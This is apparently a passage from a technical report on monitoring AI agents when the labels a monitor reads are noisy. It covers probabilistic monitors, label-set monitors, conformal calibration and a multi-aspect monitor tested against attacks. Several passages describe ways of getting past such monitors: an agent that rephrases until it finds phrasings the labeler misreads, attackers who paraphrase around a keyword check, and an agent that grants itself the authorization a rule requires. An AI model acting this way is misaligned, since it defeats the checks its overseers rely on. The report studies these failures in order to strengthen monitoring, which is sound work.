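A regulator or customer may want evidence that violations stay below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns such a limit into a limit on the alarm rate. If at most 2% of conversations may break the rule, an agent exactly at the limit would cause alarms in 5% + 2% × 90% = 6.8% of conversations. The test subtracts a margin from this figure to allow for uncertainty in D, F and the alarm rate, so that an agent at or above the limit passes at most 5% of the time.

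With exactly known error rates and 10,000 conversations, an agent passes if its alarm rate is below 6.4%, so the agent in the audit example, at 5.9%, would pass. If D and F are instead estimated from the 100 violating and 400 compliant conversations, the threshold drops to 5.0% and the same agent fails. Even an agent that never breaks the rule would pass only about half the time, because the monitor's false alarms alone put the alarm rate at 5%. Feng and colleagues call this loss from estimation the "Oracle Gap", and it affected every practical method they compared.

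## Monitors that track probabilities instead of fixed labels

The calculations in the last section apply the labeler's error rates only after the monitor gives its verdict, but a monitor can also use them while it runs. It treats each label as noisy evidence about a true event it can't observe, and keeps a probability for each state of the rule. A doubtful *refund* label raises the probability of a violation without settling the verdict, and later labels can lower that probability.

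Suppose 1% of turns contain a refund, and the labeler has β = 5% and α = 1%. In 10,000 turns it reports 95 of the 100 real refunds and adds 99 spurious ones. After one positive label, the probability of a real refund is therefore 95/194, or about 49%. By Bayes' rule,

(1% × 95%) / (1% × 95% + 99% × 1%) = 49%.

A negative label lowers the probability of a real refund from 1% to 0.05%. A positive label multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is 95% divided by 1%, or 95, raising them from 1:99 to 95:99.

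### The algorithm

To do this over a whole trace, the monitor needs a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states are hidden, plus the probability of each observation in each state. Here the true events are hidden and the labels are the observations. The rule's automaton reads the true events, so its state is hidden too.

1. Estimate from hand-checked conversations how often each event happens at each stage, and fill in the labeler's confusion matrix.
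2. Pair every state of the event model with every state of the automaton, and put all the probability on the initial pair.
3. When a label arrives, go through every pair and every event that could have happened. Multiply the pair's probability by the probability of the event and by the confusion-matrix entry for this label. Add the product to the pair that the event leads to.
4. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to 100%.
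5. Add up the pairs in which the rule is violated, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Then wait for the next label.

Steps 3 and 4 are known as the forward algorithm. The earlier method for calculating error rates needed a second copy of the automaton to track the possible labels. A running monitor doesn't need this copy because it receives the labels as input.

The next table applies the algorithm to the refund rule, using the event probabilities and confusion matrix from the earlier worked case. If the first turn were labeled *refund*, it would be almost equally likely that nothing happened and the label is wrong (89% × 1% = 0.89%) or that the agent granted an unverified refund (1% × 90% = 0.90%).

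| Turn | Label | Undecided | Satisfied | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 98.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | none | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | *refund* | 47.9% | 3.6% | 48.5% |
| 4 | *verified* | 8.1% | 82.7% | 9.2% |

A monitor with fixed labels would report a permanent violation at turn 3. The probabilistic monitor gives a 48.5% probability of a violation at that turn, and the *verified* label at turn 4 lowers it to 9.2%. In this event model, nothing happens after an unverified refund, so a verification at turn 4 suggests that the *refund* label was spurious.

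The method helps much less with missed violations. If the labeler outputs a false *verified* at turn 1 and correctly labels a refund at turn 2, the unverified refund is a violation, but the probability of a violation given those labels is only 3.0%. Most conversations with those two labels are compliant, and no threshold can separate them from the violations because their labels are identical.

### Choosing the threshold

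If the model is right, the monitor's probability is the chance that an alarm is true. With a threshold of 80%, at least 80% of alarms are true, however long the traces are. The calculation already includes the base rate. When the event has a prior probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, one positive label raises the probability only to 8.7%, and a second, independent positive label about the same event raises it to 90%.

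The probability also lets a company set a different threshold for each response. If a review costs $5 and catching an improper refund saves $100, a review pays off when the probability is above 5%. Blocking the agent could require 90%. A single label that puts the probability at 8.7% would then send the conversation to a reviewer without interrupting the customer.

### Filling gaps in a record

*Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) combines a hidden Markov model with a rule's automaton to handle missing events. Recording every event slows a program down, so some monitors record only some of them. The recorded events are correct, so the automaton's state would be known exactly if there were no gaps. At a gap, the algorithm sums over all the events that could have occurred, weighted by their probability in the model. If the number of missing events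 is unknown, it also sums over the possible numbers. A text monitor can treat every turn as a gap of one event, with the labeler's output as evidence about what that event was.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated Mars rover. The rule was that every command must eventually succeed, with no failure report in between. They generated 200 traces of 200 commands each, about half of which broke the rule, and removed 47% of the events. They learned a six-state model from half of the traces and tested it on the rest. They then grouped traces by their computed probability of compliance and compared that probability with the share of each group that complied. The average difference was 0.02, against 0.31 for a monitor that ignored the gaps. The test was somewhat easier than real use because the researchers used the full record to determine which command each missing event belonged to.

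The computed probability is exact if the hidden Markov model is exact, but the paper does not bound the error when the model isn't. The model also assumes each observation depends only on the current hidden state. For label errors, this is the independence assumption again, unless the hidden state records earlier mistakes.

The time per step grows with the square of the number of model states. According to *Monitoring with uncertainty* (2013), an overview that covers this method, state estimation often took more than ten times as much computation as monitoring the events. This overhead matters for a fast program but hardly for a chat agent, because the three-state refund monitor needs only a few multiplications per turn, while the labeler may need a call to a language model. Tracking many rules jointly can still be a problem, since 27 three-state rules have 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion, combinations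 of states. Calculating each rule separately needs only 81 automaton states in total, multiplied by the size of the event model, and still gives the right probability for each rule.

### How accurate can such a monitor become?

A. Prasad Sistla and co-authors studied the limits of monitors that have access only to a random system's observations. *Monitoring Techniques for Safety Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a summary of the project, uses two measures. *Acceptance accuracy* is the probability that the monitor raises no alarm on a run that obeys the rule, which equals one minus the false-alarm rate. *Rejection accuracy* is the probability that it raises an alarm on a run that breaks the rule. A system is *monitorable* if monitors exist with both accuracies arbitrarily close to 100%, and *strongly monitorable* if a single monitor reaches 100% on both.

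Kiefer and Sistla (2015), in *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains*, reduce monitorability to the simpler question of whether a monitor can tell from one sequence of observations which of two hidden Markov chains produced it. One chain produces the observations of violating runs, and the other produces those of compliant runs. They prove that a monitor can do this with any desired accuracy exactly when some set of infinite sequences has probability 1 under one chain and 0 under the other. An algorithm can check this condition in polynomial time, which corrects an earlier claim that monitorability is undecidable. Strong monitorability is much harder to check (PSPACE-complete).

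For a monitorable system, one can construct a monitor that takes a fixed number of observations, compares how likely they are under the two chains, and reports the likelier chain. Its error probability falls exponentially as the number of observations grows, and no other monitor using the same observations has a larger difference between its alarm rates on violating and compliant runs.

A second version has no fixed length and raises an alarm once the observations are, say, 100 times as likely under the violating chain. It eventually catches a violating run with probability 1 and has at most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm on a compliant one. The reasoning is the same as for the bets in Li's test for a drifting labeler. By contrast, when a monitor with fixed labels checks the rule "*p* never happens", its false-alarm rate approaches 100% as the trace gets longer.

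These theorems assume that both chains are known exactly and that the run never ends. In the refund example, the agent keeps granting refunds on 2% of turns after a verification but does nothing more after an unverified refund. The labeler therefore reports *refund* on 2.8% of later turns in the first case and 1% in the second, so the system is monitorable. But after a violation, the evidence would take about 600 further turns, on average, to reach 100 to 1, and the conversation has only 50. If neither kind of conversation contained any further refunds, the later labels would look the same, and even an infinite conversation wouldn't be enough to tell them apart.

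Other work relaxes some of these assumptions. The method in *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* (2020) works without knowing the chain's size or probabilities, but it monitors the chain's run directly instead of through noisy observations. *On Probabilistic Monitorability*, by Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, gives a probabilistic meaning to verdicts on finite, partial traces, which is closer to the case of a conversation that ends.

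### When the event probabilities are unknown

A company may know its labeler's error rates but not how often customers will push for an improper refund. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) handles this by leaving some choices in the model without a probability. In its example, an airplane is about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The plane's sensor gives noisy readings of the vehicle's position, and nobody knows how likely the driver is to cross. The monitor considers every way the open choices could be made and reports the highest resulting risk.

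Suppose the prior probability of an unverified refund could be anywhere between 0.1% and 5%. After one positive label with α = 1% and β = 5%, the probability that the refund was actually unverified is between 8.7% and 83%. A worst-case monitor has to use 83%, so it would raise many false alarms if the true probability is near the bottom of the range. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) learns hidden Markov models with such probability ranges from data.

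Junges and colleagues prove that the open choices can exponentially increase the memory a monitor needs. If a model has no open choices, the monitor stores one probability per state, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace. Each way of making the choices gives a different set of probabilities. They construct models with 2n + 1 states for which the monitor must store 2^n of these sets, and show that dropping any of them can make it underestimate a later risk. Unrolling the model along the observed trace avoids this exponential growth and takes polynomial time, but memory use grows with every observation.

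They also show that deleting small probabilities to save memory can make the error arbitrarily large. A monitor with fixed labels is an extreme case of this. In the refund example, there is still a 9% probability that the customer is unverified after a *verified* label at turn 1, and the fixed monitor in effect sets it to zero.

In the experiments, the monitor had one second to process each observation. On one airport model with about 21,000 states, the direct method completed all 50 traces. On a similar model whose sensor had two hidden states, it completed none. The unrolling method completed all 50 there, but on a version with twice as many states, one of its two solvers finished only 11 traces of 500 steps. An engineer needs a sensor with its own state to represent errors that last several turns, as in the two-state error models for vehicles. Adding such a sensor takes little extra computation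 when all the probabilities are known, but it can take far more when the model also has open choices.

Another way to save time is to do most of the computation before the system runs. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (van der Maas and Junges, 2025) builds a small automaton that raises an alarm when the risk passes a threshold, so the monitor doesn't have to calculate probabilities during the run. But proving such an automaton correct is coNP-hard, so no known method is efficient in all cases.

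### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. A 50% chance could mean that the monitor knows nothing or that it has seen strong evidence on both sides. Herd, Kelly and Stolle (2026), in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, keep the two apart by replacing each true-or-false proposition with an opinion. An opinion has three parts that add up to 1. With r observations for a proposition and s against it, they are

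- belief: r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief: s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2)

With no observations, uncertainty is 100%. With ten observations for and ten against, belief and disbelief are 45.5% each and uncertainty is 9.1%. If the prior probability is 50%, both opinions correspond to a probability of 50%, but only the first would be a good reason to look for more evidence.

The operators "eventually" and "always" then combine the opinions from successive steps. Herd and colleagues let the user choose how to combine them. Cumulative fusion treats each observation as independent, so uncertainty shrinks as observations arrive. Averaging fusion is meant for observations that depend on each other. The monitor gives a verdict when the combined opinion crosses a threshold, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace and the size of the formula.

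The choice of method can reverse the verdict. In one artificial trace, a vehicle's belief that it is safe stays high, drops suddenly and recovers. The monitor reports that "always safe" is satisfied when it uses cumulative fusion, but violated when it uses a method called consensus and compromise. In another trace, belief in an obstacle slowly rises, and the monitor takes until step 55 of 80 to report it with cumulative fusion, later than with the other two methods.

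Cumulative fusion suits questions that depend on many observations, such as whether a sensor is reliable. It suits a rule like "the agent never discloses an address" much less, because one disclosure breaks the rule whatever happened at the other turns. If 49 turns count as evidence against a disclosure and one counts as evidence for it, cumulative fusion gives "no disclosure" a belief of 94% and a disbelief of 2%. A monitor that reports a violation only when disbelief is strong would not report this one.

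Subjective LTL also has no "until" operator yet, so it can't express the refund rule in its usual form. Herd and colleagues tested it only on artificial traces. An engineer would still have to convert a labeler's output into opinions.

### Predicting violations before they happen

The same kind of model can estimate what an agent will do next. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and steps in when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Each state in the chain records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. The transition probabilities come from counting how often one state follows another. With the stove off and the robot in the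 kitchen, the stove came on at the next step in 31 of 184 cases, so that transition gets a probability of 16.8%.

They tested ProbGuard on the driving program Apollo in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation, and measured false alarms on separate safe runs:

| Alarm when the probability of staying safe is below | Safe runs flagged | Warning time before the violation |
|---|---|---|
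| 30% | 0% | 0.01 to 15.8 seconds |
| 50% | 75% | 0.01 to 23.0 seconds |
| 70% | 100% | 0.8 to 38.7 seconds |

The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, came at a setting that also flagged every safe run, so it isn't evidence that the monitor can distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones that early. The 30% threshold is more useful, but in three of the seven scenarios its warning came less than a second before the violation.

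For household agents run by GPT-4o-mini, safety and task completion depended on what the monitor did after an alarm. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and 59.4% completed the task. Stopping the agent whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe runs to 2.6%, but only 10.4% of runs completed the task. Sending the agent a warning instead left 14.1% of runs unsafe, and 47.7% completed the task.

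ProbGuard comes with a proof that, given enough recorded runs, the estimated probability is close to the true one. The driving models needed between 185 and 1,016 runs for an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, but the experiments used 30, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The guarantee also assumes that the future depends only on the current combination of facts. If a robot that has forgotten the stove once is more likely to forget it again, the chain needs another state to record that.

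ProbGuard takes the current state as given and has no model of labeling errors. Junges and colleagues' formula shows how to add one. It multiplies the risk in each state by the probability of being in that state and adds up the products. Suppose the risk is 2% if the robot is in the kitchen and 40% if it has left with the stove on. If the labels make the first state 80% likely and the second 20% likely, the combined risk is 9.6%, whereas a monitor that accepted "in the kitchen" as fact would use 2%.

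### Dependence on the event model

Unlike a monitor with fixed labels, a probabilistic monitor relies on assumptions about how agents usually behave, and wrong assumptions can outweigh correct labels. In the example of the unverified refund at turn 40, a labeler that makes no mistakes reports nothing for 39 turns and then *refund*. The fixed-label monitor correctly reports a violation, but the probabilistic monitor from the worked example gives a violation a probability of only 10.6%.

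The cause is the assumption that every agent has a 10% chance of verifying the customer at each turn. Under that assumption, 39 turns without a verification are so unlikely that it is more likely the classifier missed one. Before the refund, the monitor already puts the probability that the agent verified the customer at 73%. But some agents may never verify customers. Changing the model so that 5% of conversations never include a verification raises the probability of a violation from 10.6% to 21%.

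The 9.2% figure in the four-turn table is equally fragile because it depends on agents never verifying a customer after an improper refund. If such agents still run a check with a probability of 10% per turn, the *verified* label at turn 4 is no longer evidence against a violation, and the probability of a violation stays at about 50%.

Errors in the estimates of α and β matter too. If the true α is 3% instead of 1%, the 49% from the first example should be 24%. Using the labeler's stated probabilities instead of fixed labels preserves information, but only if those probabilities are calibrated. Tests of language-model judges show that their probabilities often aren't.

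Even a calibrated probability can cause errors in the monitor, because it already includes the base rate of the calibration data. If half of the calibration examples were refunds, a probability of 50% is no evidence either way. If 1% were refunds, the same 50% multiplies the odds of a refund by 99. The engineer therefore has to divide the classifier's odds by the odds in the calibration data before passing them to the monitor, which would otherwise count the base rate twice.

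### Counting one mistake several times

The most dangerous error is to treat repeated labels as independent when they share a cause. Suppose an agent discusses another customer's account either in every turn of a stretch or in none of them. The prior probability that it does is 1%, and the classifier has a false positive rate of α = 1% and a false negative rate of β = 5% on each turn. If its errors are independent across turns, every positive label multiplies the odds by 95.

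If runs of errors last ten turns on average, the first label is as informative as before, but the second adds very little. The chance of another spurious label after a spurious one is 90%, and the chance of another correct label after a correct one is 99.5%, so each further label multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

| Positive labels in a row | Probability if errors are independent | Probability if errors last 10 turns on average |
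|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 54.0% |
| 5 | more than 99.9999% | 58.9% |

A monitor that assumes independence and has a 95% threshold raises an alarm after the second label. If errors persist, the first two labels would trigger about 95 true alarms and 89 false ones in 10,000 such stretches. The monitor would assign each alarm a probability of 98.9%, but only 51.5% would be true. Raising the threshold to 99.9% would hardly help, because the third label brings the assigned probability above that too.

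The same happens when several judges label one turn. If three judges make independent errors, three positive labels raise the probability of an event from 1% to 99.99%. If all three instead wrongly flag the same 0.6% of turns and correctly flag the same 90% of real events, the probability rises only to 60%.

An engineer can correct for persistent errors by adding the labeler's current condition, working or failing, to the hidden state. The monitor then calculates the last column of the table, if someone has measured how long errors last. In Subjective LTL, the user can choose averaging instead of cumulative fusion, but this also requires knowing how closely the labels are related.

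Some errors last for the whole conversation, for instance when the labeler always misreads a certain way of writing account numbers. If this affects 0.6% of harmless stretches, any number of positive labels is at most 1/0.006, or about 167, times as likely under a violation as without one. With a prior of 1%, the probability of a violation then can't exceed 63%. To go higher, the monitor needs evidence that fails for different reasons, such as a log of the accounts the agent opened.

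## Monitors that can answer "unknown"

A monitor can work with sets of labels. The labeler outputs a set of possible labels for each turn, and the monitor gives a definite verdict only if every trace that fits those sets leads to the same verdict. Otherwise it returns "unknown". Unlike a probabilistic monitor, this kind of monitor doesn't need an estimate of how often each event happens.

"Unknown" means that the labels don't settle what has already happened. It differs from "undecided", which means that the answer depends on future events and occurs even with perfect labels.

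### Tracking a set of states

For the refund rule, the monitor keeps a set of the states the rule could be in (undecided, satisfied or violated). At each turn it applies every possible label to every state in the set and collects the results, so it doesn't have to list all the possible traces.

| Turn | Possible labels | Possible states | Has the agent broken the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | undecided | no |
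| 2 | none or *verified* | undecided, satisfied | no |
| 3 | none | undecided, satisfied | no |
| 4 | *refund* | satisfied, violated | unknown |

A later event can sometimes resolve the uncertainty. If the labeler had left both "none" and *refund* possible at turn 2, the possible states would be "undecided" and "violated". A certain *refund* at turn 3 would then leave only "violated". The monitor could report a violation, though not whether it happened at turn 2 or turn 3.

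These answers are right as long as the labeler's set contains the true label at every turn. The monitor's set contains the true state at the start. If it contains the true state before a turn and the labeler's set contains the true label, the monitor's new set will contain the true next state. So when every state in the monitor's set gives the same answer, that answer is correct. This holds whether or not the labeler's errors are independent, and however customers behave.

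The drawback is that a set doesn't show how likely each possibility is. In the probabilistic monitor's four-turn example, a *verified* label after a doubtful *refund* lowered the probability of a violation from 48.5% to 9.2%. Once a set contains "violated", it always will, because no later label leads out of that state.

### When a missing label is not a "no"

Standard monitors can't represent this kind of doubt, because they treat any proposition missing from an event as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* illustrates the problem with a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One rule allows the rover to abort its mission and return to base only if there is gamma radiation. In the example trace, the rover returns at a step with no gamma reading, so a standard monitor reports a violation. That verdict is unsupported if the radiation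 sensor was broken. The monitor also reports that a rule about moving on from a barrel without a cut is satisfied, only because the trace contains no record of a cut.

The paper replaces each proposition with two. For example, one stands for "gamma radiation is present" and the other for "gamma radiation is absent". If a step contains neither, the information is missing. The engineer must also rewrite the formula by moving every "not" directly in front of a proposition and then replacing "not *p*" with "*p* is absent". An engineer can also declare that the monitor cannot tell certain propositions apart, which would suit a labeler that confuses successful and failed identity checks.

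With explicit absence, an alarm requires much more evidence. The monitor can report an unverified refund at turn 40 only if the labeler has ruled out a verification at each of the 40 turns. The paper also defines a "rational" monitor, which can change what it observes while it runs. A text monitor could similarly consult the identity database whenever a doubtful *verified* label would affect the verdict.

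### Errors that come without a warning

Sets of possible labels and explicit markers for missing labels help only if the labeler flags uncertain turns, and it often gives a wrong label without flagging it. Research on noisy runtime verification studies which verdicts a monitor can still give when we know what kind of error may occur but not where.

The field grew out of unreliable communication. Data from NASA's Mars Science Laboratory rover arrives out of order, and some low-priority messages come days late. Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister (2021), in *What can we monitor over unreliable channels?*, model such problems as four changes to a trace:

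- Loss removes an event.
- Stutter repeats an event.
- Reordering swaps two neighboring events.
- Corruption replaces an event with a different one.

A labeling error, whether a missed label or a spurious one, is a corruption because the turn is still in the trace but with the wrong set of propositions. Loss would mean the whole turn is missing.

Kauffman and colleagues call a rule immune to a kind of noise if the noise can never change the verdict. A weaker requirement applies to one verdict at a time. "Violated" is trustworthy if the original trace broke the rule whenever the received trace does. Applied to two of the rules in this report's examples, the definitions give:

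| Noise | *p* never happens | No refund before a verification |
|---|---|---|
| Stutter | immune | immune |
| Reordering | immune | not immune, a swap can reverse the verdict |
| Loss | "violated" is trustworthy | neither "violated" nor "satisfied" is trustworthy |
| Corruption | no verdict is trustworthy | no verdict is trustworthy |

The result in the last row applies beyond these two rules. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) restates the theory in a logic called EDMon, which adds operators to LTL for what a finite trace already determines and for what noise may have changed. The paper proves that any rule immune to corruption gets the same verdict on every trace. Either every trace obeys it, every trace breaks it, or no finite trace decides it. The rule that every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation is immune, but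 only because its verdict is always "undecided".

The proof builds on Kauffman and colleagues' result that a rule immune to one corruption is immune to any number. Enough corruptions can turn any trace into any other of the same length, so an immune rule must give all traces of that length the same verdict. If the verdict at some length is "violated", every trace breaks the rule, and if it is "satisfied", every trace obeys it.

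Restating the theory also exposed some mistakes in the 2021 paper, though the corruption theorem needed no correction. For example, the paper claimed that a "satisfied" verdict is trustworthy under loss only for rules that tolerate inserted events. The rule "*p* always holds" is a counterexample. It doesn't tolerate inserted events, but its "satisfied" verdict is trivially trustworthy because no monitor ever gives it.

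### What a limit on the errors buys

The theorem allows any label to be wrong. If the number of wrong labels is limited, some conclusions become certain again. Ferguson and colleagues prove that when at most *l* labels in a trace are wrong, *k* + *l* reports of an event show that it happened at least *k* times. For example, if at most two labels are wrong, three reports of a disclosed address prove that the agent disclosed at least one. They also show that this is the most sensitive test possible, since any weaker condition on the reports could hold without *k* real events.

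Conversely, if the monitor receives fewer than *k* reports, it can conclude only that fewer than *k* + *l* events occurred. If even one label may be wrong, a conversation with no reports could still contain a disclosure, so the monitor can never certify it as clean.

No real labeler has a guaranteed maximum number of errors, so an engineer has to pick a limit that errors rarely exceed. At α = 1%, a harmless 50-turn conversation has a 1.4% chance of containing more than two spurious labels if errors are independent. If errors come in runs averaging ten turns, the chance is 4.6%.

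Two unreliable sources can together establish more than either could alone if they fail in different ways. Suppose a tool log has swapped at most one pair of neighboring events, and a text labeler has mislabeled at most one event. Both show an account lookup, then a verification, then a refund. From the log alone, the refund could have come before the verification. But then the labeler would have mislabeled two events, one more than we assumed possible. Ferguson and colleagues prove that whenever two such sources agree on a sequence, every event except the last is certain. In the example, the first two events must have been the lookup and then the verification, so the agent verified the customer before issuing any refund.

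A monitor can also do better if it can detect where its information is incomplete. In *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019), messages may arrive late or never, but they carry numbers that let the monitor determine whether a component did nothing during an interval or a message is missing. A labeler can similarly flag a doubtful turn by returning several labels for it. The monitor's reliability then depends on how often those sets of labels contain the true one.

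### Label sets with a chosen coverage

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a classifier's scores into such sets. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s. The engineer chooses the coverage, which is the probability that a set contains the true label, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Label *n* turns by hand, none of them from the classifier's training data.
2. For each turn, subtract the probability that the classifier gave to the true label from 1. A high score means that it considered the true label unlikely.
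3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Multiply *n* + 1 by the coverage, round up to get *k*, and use the *k*-th score as the cutoff.
4. For a new turn, compute the score that each label would have if it were the true one. Put every label at or below the cutoff into the set.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new turn comes from the same source as the *n* hand-checked ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. So the chance that it is one of the *k* lowest is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least the chosen coverage.

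For 99.9% coverage, this takes at least 999 hand-checked turns, and with exactly 999 the cutoff is the highest score among them. If the lowest probability the classifier gave to any true label was 2%, every label with at least 2% goes into the set. A turn with 90% for *verified*, 9% for "none" and 1% for *refund* then gets the set "*verified* or none". For 99% coverage with the same turns, the cutoff is the tenth-highest score. If that corresponds to a probability of 20%, the example turn gets *verified* alone.

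This works even if the probabilities aren't calibrated, but bad probabilities make the sets large. Qi and colleagues tested judges that were more than 99.9% confident even when they were wrong. For such a judge, the cutoff would have to admit labels with a probability below 0.1%, and most sets would then contain several labels.

With 99.9% coverage at each of 50 turns, the sum bound limits the chance that any set misses the true label to 50 × 0.1% = 5%. So in at least 95% of conversations, every definite answer is right, even if errors persist. This assumes that each turn has one set covering the whole label, since separate sets for *verified* and *refund* would double the bound to 10%.

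The 95% refers to conversations and not to alarms, so most alarms could still be false when violations are rare.

Coverage is also an average over all kinds of turns. If 1% of turns contain a refund, the sets could omit *refund* on a tenth of those turns and still reach 99.9% overall. Calibrating separately on refund turns solves this, but the same coverage then requires 999 hand-checked refund turns. The guarantee is also an average over possible hand-checked samples. With 999 turns, there is a 5% chance that the sets miss the true label more than 0.3% of the time, which matches the 3/n rule.

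### Calibrating on whole conversations

The sum bound is too conservative when errors come in runs, because it counts each turn of a run as a separate chance to fail. The engineer can instead treat a whole conversation as one case, keeping only the highest score of any turn in each hand-checked conversation and calculating the cutoff from these maxima. At 95% coverage, the probability that every set in a new conversation contains the true label is then at least 95%, without a sum bound.

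If a labeler is wrong at 1% of turns and its errors last ten turns on average, only 5.8% of 50-turn conversations contain an error. To get the true label into the set at every turn in 95% of conversations, whole-conversation calibration has to widen the sets only enough to cover a few of those conversations. The per-turn method has to cut the miss rate from 1% to 0.1%, however long the errors last.

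The smallest possible sample is 19 conversations, or 950 turns, which is about as much reading as the per-turn method requires. But with so few conversations, there is a 5% probability that the true coverage is below about 85%. With 500 conversations it would usually lie between 93% and 97%.

### When the agent adapts

Both versions require exchangeability, which means that shuffling the hand-checked cases and the new one would not change how probable the data are. Conversations drawn at random from the same customers, agent and labeler satisfy this. The per-turn method needs turns from many different conversations, because successive turns of one conversation are not exchangeable when greetings come early and refunds late. A new version of the agent, or customers who write in another language, can also break the assumption.

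An agent that reacts to the monitor is harder to deal with. Suppose the sets miss the true label on one turn in 1,000, and some of these failures come from one phrasing that confirms an identity without checking it. That phrasing is rare in the calibration data. Once the monitor blocks refunds, an agent that rephrases after each refusal may find the phrasing by chance and then repeat it. If the company trains its agent to avoid alarms, the training rewards the phrasings that the labeler gets wrong. The sets could then fail in most conversations that contain an improper refund, even though the calibration was correct for the earlier conversations.

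Recalibrating on conversations recorded with the blocking monitor in place helps until the agent changes again. Some conformal methods instead adjust the cutoff after every observed mistake, which keeps the long-run average error rate close to the target without assuming exchangeability. However, they need the true label soon after each turn, and a good average over several months does not guarantee a low error rate in any particular conversation.

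### The price in "unknown" answers

The set monitor converts many wrong verdicts into "unknown" ones. How many depends on how often the labeler leaves more than one label possible. Suppose it fails to rule out a refund on 1% of empty turns, independently on each turn. In a 50-turn conversation with no refund and no identity check, one such turn is enough to add "violated" permanently to the set of possible verdicts. The final verdict is "unknown" in 39.5% of these conversations, the same share in which a monitor with fixed labels and α = 1% would raise a false alarm. If wider label sets raise the rate of ambiguous turns to 3%, the share of "unknown" verdicts rises to 78%.

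For the improper refund at turn 40, suppose that at each of the 39 earlier turns there is an independent 1% chance that the labeler can't rule out a verification. The monitor will then return "unknown" in 32% of these conversations. With fixed labels and the same error rate, it would return "satisfied" in that 32% and miss the violation.

The company then has to decide how to treat "unknown". If it raises an alarm, the monitor misses a violation only when a set omits a true label, but there are many false alarms. If it doesn't, false alarms also occur only when a set omits a true label, but the monitor misses the violations it is unsure about.

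A better use is to send the doubtful turn to a person or a second check. If 1% of turns are doubtful, 1,000 harmless conversations with 50,000 turns in total produce about 500 turns to review. Many of these can be skipped because the doubt can't affect the answer, as when an earlier turn certainly contains a verification.

### A monitor with four verdicts

Doubt can also come from the kind of component that made the judgment. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring agents that plan medical evacuations and military supply transports in a simulation. In one scenario, an agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo manifest and sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable alone, but the manifest's free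 text mentions ammunition, and an aircraft under that marking may carry only medical material.

Three monitors check each call. One tracks where aircraft and data may go, another tracks the order and timing of actions, and the third checks what the text means. Each returns "satisfied", "presumably satisfied", "presumably violated" or "violated", and the most severe of the three verdicts counts. "Presumably" means that a heuristic produced the judgment, not that later events could change it, since none of the rules concerns the future. By design, a heuristic alone can lead to "presumably violated" but never to a definite refusal.

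The system tries each call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the verdict permits. Under the default policy it refuses only "violated" calls and passes "presumably violated" ones to a human operator. The precautionary policy refuses both. Kekatos and colleagues tested nine attacks and nine harmless runs in each of the two military settings, with identical results because they had built the second set to mirror the first:

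| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Any one of the three monitors | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair of monitors | 33% | 0% |
| All three, default policy | 11% | 0% |
| All three, precautionary policy | 0% | 0% |
| A guardrail that checks each call separately | 67% | 33% |

The policies' results differ on one attack, in which a patient record carried no official marking and only a text check identified it as sensitive. The default policy sent this call to the operator, which the test counts as a success for the attacker. Nine attacks are too few for a reliable rate, since zero successes out of nine is compatible with a true rate of up to 30%. In a further test of 400 random variations per setting, the full system missed no attack and refused no harmless run. This lowers the upper limit to about 2%, but only for variations on the existing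 attacks.

The text check was a fixed list of words, neither learned nor calibrated, so a verdict of "presumably violated" has no error rate and means only that a word matched. An attacker can evade the check by paraphrasing. Kekatos and colleagues call a conformal classifier the natural replacement but have not tried one, so the experiment doesn't show how often a calibrated text check would be inconclusive or what drawbacks the precautionary policy would then have.

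The results also suggest that the system separates presumption from proof less strictly than its design implies. In another attack, the agent releases a "sanitized" summary that still contains patient details. Only the text monitor catches it, through a rule that requires a match from the word list. The default policy stops this attack, so the system must have classified it as a definite violation. The summary's origin in a marked record is a hard fact, but the system relies on the heuristic to determine whether the summary still contains patient details.

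A larger test ran a simple planning program that ignores the rules on releasing data, both with and without the monitor. Without the monitor, all 400 missions delivered the patient record, but 77% broke a rule. With it, none broke a rule and 85% delivered the record. Most of the missions that failed had no permitted route. The two policies gave the same results because every record had an official marking, so no presumptive verdict arose.

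A definite verdict can also be wrong if it is based on wrong events. The random variations showed that the monitor looked up the same authorization under two different names, and it had refused all 33 harmless runs in which the agent opened a permitted data channel. The researchers also found three tools that could store a record in a forbidden place without triggering the location check. In another test, the agent granted itself the authorization a rule required and then released the data. The researchers fixed this by recording who issued each authorization and ignoring any the agent issued.
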